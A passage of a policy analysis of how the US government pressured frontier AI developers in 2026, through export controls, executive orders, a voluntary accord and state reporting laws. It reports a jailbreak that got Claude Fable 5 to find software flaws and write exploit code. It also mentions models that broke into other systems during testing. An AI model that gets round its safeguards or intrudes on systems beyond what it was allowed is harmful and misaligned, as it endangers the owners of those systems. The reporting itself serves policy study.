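Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, responded on March 4 by proposing an amendment to the renewal bill. It would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to let the government use high-risk technology in ways that could harm US citizens. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it 25 to 16, along party lines.

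Liccardo accepted that the Pentagon could ignore Anthropic's advice or buy from someone else, but he objected to the Pentagon punishing the company for seeking limits. He compared Anthropic to a jet manufacturer telling pilots when to brake. Pentagon officials had promised to follow the law, but Liccardo replied that there was hardly any AI law to follow. He also argued engineers can't discuss the dangers of AI honestly in a "climate of fear". According to the transcript his office published, *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026), he said the Pentagon had "invoked" the Act, although it had only threatened to.

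Republicans mostly argued that the amendment didn't belong in this bill. Warren Davidson, who sponsored the renewal, called it "out of place" in a normally bipartisan law and said Congress hadn't yet decided how to approach AI. The committee's chairman, French Hill, worried that it could undercut the government's authority. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* reports that he also said someone will always object to how the military uses what it buys, and that this doesn't make the government's response retaliation. Both men said they wanted to keep working with Democrats on AI policy.

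Hill also said the Act should be about managing scarcity. He meant this as a reason to keep the Anthropic dispute out of the bill, but it is an equally good argument against Hegseth's threat, because the Pentagon already had Claude and objected to the terms.

The amendment might not have prevented Hegseth from carrying out that threat, because it was aimed at blacklisting, which the Pentagon did under other laws. An order under the Act would instead have required Anthropic to keep supplying the government. To rule out such an order, Congress would probably have to change Title I, for example by barring the President from using it to remove a supplier's safety restrictions.

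## Which other powers reach a developer without a government contract?

In June 2026, less than four months after Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department ordered restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models from all its customers. The department relied on export controls, which limit what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. These controls apply to a company whether or not it sells to the government.

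### How an export rule shut down a model at home

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

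An export rule can affect people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in Boston, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Someone on a work visa counts as a foreigner under this rule, but a permanent resident doesn't. Lutnick's order therefore covered many users in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees.

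Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Americans lost access even though Lutnick hadn't ordered the company to cut them off. A developer that already verified citizenship could have kept serving its American customers. The order didn't stop Anthropic from training new models or from letting its American staff use these two.

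Lutnick could act quickly because he used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company that it needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't need to.

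### The disputed jailbreak

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and Anthropic's, which was that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws.

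Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. It reported that several less capable ones found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If those tests were sound, the order removed very little danger, because an attacker could have used another model.

Kessler told the committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department. Anthropic wrote that researchers from that center considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That is the company's account, but it is hard to reconcile with an emergency ban.

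### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

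The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreigner, including Canadians. The government also had to explain why using a model remotely counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

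The government could reply that a foreign developer can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed export rule doesn't cover the finished programs that companies sell, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

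Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it helped someone build a hacking tool. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers. The government would have had the strongest case if it had controlled only the weights, which would have affected foreign employees who work with them but not ordinary users.

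No court appears to have ruled on these questions. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which let the government argue that the judge had nothing left to decide.

A developer that sued would face another obstacle, because the 2018 law exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency. The developer would instead have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. If it ignored the order while waiting for a ruling, its executives could face up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act.

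### The price of getting the models back

Anthropic complied and negotiated. On June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for that model. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, citing a BIS evaluation of the risks the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days.

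Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

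Anthropic separately promised to give government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and to support them with its own technical staff and computing power. The government would probably have struggled to get all of this under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which covers only information.

A single company made these concessions while two of its valuable products were offline. A developer with few foreign users would have had less reason to make them, and one with a better legal case might have challenged the order. The order was also poorly suited to making a model safer. Rozenshtein pointed out while it was in force that a control on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

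In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic supported giving the government the power to stop releases if Congress created that power with a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. The company argued that the June 12 order met none of those conditions.

### Thirty days of early access

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump set up a much gentler process in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

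Trump also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). Trump canceled the signing of that draft in May because he was concerned it would slow American companies down.

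The test covers only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a dangerous biological virus wouldn't qualify, although biological weapons were among the main risks behind the 2023 reporting requirement.

Section 3(c) of Trump's executive order states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. This is narrower than a promise that the government won't require one. Trump didn't give up any power that agencies have under other laws, and another clause expressly preserves those powers. Commerce could therefore issue its export order without contradicting the text of section 3(c), even if it contradicted the spirit. The executive order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

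A voluntary system has the same weaknesses as contracts because a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps in coverage, and Just Security's article argues that a voluntary system can't bind the developers it is most important to bind.

Officials finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fears that the government was quietly deciding who got a head start. In September, a group of advocates asked Trump to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders didn't know which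 models it covered or who could read it. A small developer might not know how to follow the framework or whether officials applied it equally to its rivals.

### Did GPT-5.6 need permission?

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 model, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a green light for a broad launch.

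The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites this as evidence that the voluntary process has become a licensing system in practice. It argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and couldn't treat a request as optional. The center is a liberal think tank, and Conner wrote both this paper and the October article.

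The timing supports this. Fable had been unavailable for two weeks when OpenAI agreed to the limited launch. According to Sacks, Anthropic had refused a government request shortly before the export order. Kessler later explicitly linked the two processes when he was asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's pathway.

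A license normally permits something the law otherwise forbids, but no law forbade OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as a textbook case of soft law, with no legally enforceable punishment for a company that ignores it. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to agree. A short delay would cost it much less than withdrawing the model after launch, and the company called the limited release a short-term step toward wider availability.

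The launch also came more than a month before officials finished the framework, so it isn't evidence of how the finished version works. Officials may have improvised because Anthropic's jailbreak had alarmed them. If a developer later released a covered model against the government's wishes and suffered no consequences, the claim of a hidden license would look much weaker.

For about 12 days, OpenAI acted as though it needed permission, probably in large part because of the threat of export controls. This is strong evidence of pressure on one launch, but it does little to show that a licensing system exists. In one respect, OpenAI was worse off than an applicant for a real license, who could consult published criteria and usually appeal a decision.

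### A promise to hire auditors

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

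- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

Unlike Executive Order 14409, the accord covers biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. It also covers models that break into other systems without anyone intending it. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed such incidents from testing.

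The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors, and announce a timetable for the technical controls by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

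Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI companies haven't agreed on when the auditors they hire must finish. Developers will presumably choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts. But financial auditors must follow detailed legal rules on independence and on what to check, and the accord has no equivalent rules for AI auditors.

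The task force that oversees the accord also wants early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is in charge of building the reporting system. In October, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If a company refused to report, the government could use section 705 to demand the information.

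### If a signatory withdraws

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as "morally binding". A company would therefore break no law by withdrawing, and the government could not fine it under the accord. The other five companies' promises would presumably stand, though each might be less willing to pay for audits if a competitor had stopped.

If a developer left a voluntary agreement, the Commerce Department could still threaten export controls, and the Pentagon could refuse to buy from the company or try to designate it a supply chain risk. Leaving the agreement doesn't by itself meet the legal conditions for these measures. After June, however, a developer's lawyers could hardly advise it that leaving was free of risk.

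A company that quietly stopped keeping its promises might be in more legal trouble than one that openly withdrew from them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive their customers, which could include a developer that advertised outside audits it no longer had. California law could also make some of these promises enforceable.

### Reporting to California and New York

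California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same general threshold as Biden's 2023 order. The law counts fine-tuning and other later changes toward the total, a question BIS had left open. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

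These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and use outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

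They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

The definition of a critical incident is fairly narrow. Most of its categories require injury, death, or a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test, the break-in might not qualify, although the federal task force would want it reported.

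Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework or for missing or false reports. If the developer had included the accord's outside audits in that framework, California's attorney general could sue it for skipping them. The developer could change the framework, but would have to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't set a safety standard that models must meet or let officials block a release.

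New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report any incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

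An earlier version of the New York bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed that ban. Both states now mainly require developers to provide information. Unlike BIS in 2024, they make developers publish much of it, so researchers and customers can compare what a company promised with what it did.

### Federal attempts to override the states

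President Trump revoked Biden's order, but he can't repeal a state law. In December 2025, he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order aimed at state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also sought to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws. A developer covered by SB 53 must still comply with it unless a court rules against the law or California changes it.

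Congress could override both laws by statute. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In March 2026, the White House proposed a national framework that would replace state AI laws with a federal approach and create no new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed the framework as a proposal in July 2026, and Congress doesn't appear to have enacted it since.

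If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their reporting duties, developers would lose their main ongoing legal obligation to disclose safety information. The government could still survey them under section 705, but only if it chose to.

### The measures compared

The table also includes section 705 and Title I of the Defense Production Act.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it yields | Penalty | Access to courts | Who can end it |
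|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 705 of the Act** | Any person or company the government questions | Information | Fine and up to a year in prison; contempt for defying a court order | The company can object when the government seeks a court order | The President can stop using it; Congress can repeal it or let it expire |
| **Title I of the Act** | Any company able to fill the order | Supply; power over safe conduct is doubtful | Fine and up to a year in prison | The company can sue, but would probably obey first | The President can withdraw an order; Congress can repeal the power or let it expire |
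| **Export controls** | Companies that share controlled technology with foreigners | Can cut off supply; Anthropic offered information and safer conduct to restore it | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for willful violations; civil fines | Narrow, because the usual review of agency decisions doesn't apply | Commerce can withdraw a control; Congress can change the law |
| **Executive Order 14409** | Nobody; developers choose to take part | Information through early testing, and early supply to trusted partners | None, though officials can threaten export controls | The order creates no enforceable rights | The President; a developer can also stop taking part |
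| **White House Accord** | Six signatories, morally but not legally | Promises of safe conduct | None | No duty under the accord to enforce or contest | Any signatory can leave; the President can abandon it |
| **California's SB 53** | Frontier developers, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Information, and safe conduct as far as the developer's own framework requires | Up to $1 million per violation | The state must sue, and the developer can defend itself | California's legislature, Congress or a court |
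| **New York's RAISE Act** | Large frontier developers, from January 1, 2027 | Mainly information | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | The state must sue, and the developer can defend itself | New York's legislature, Congress or a court |
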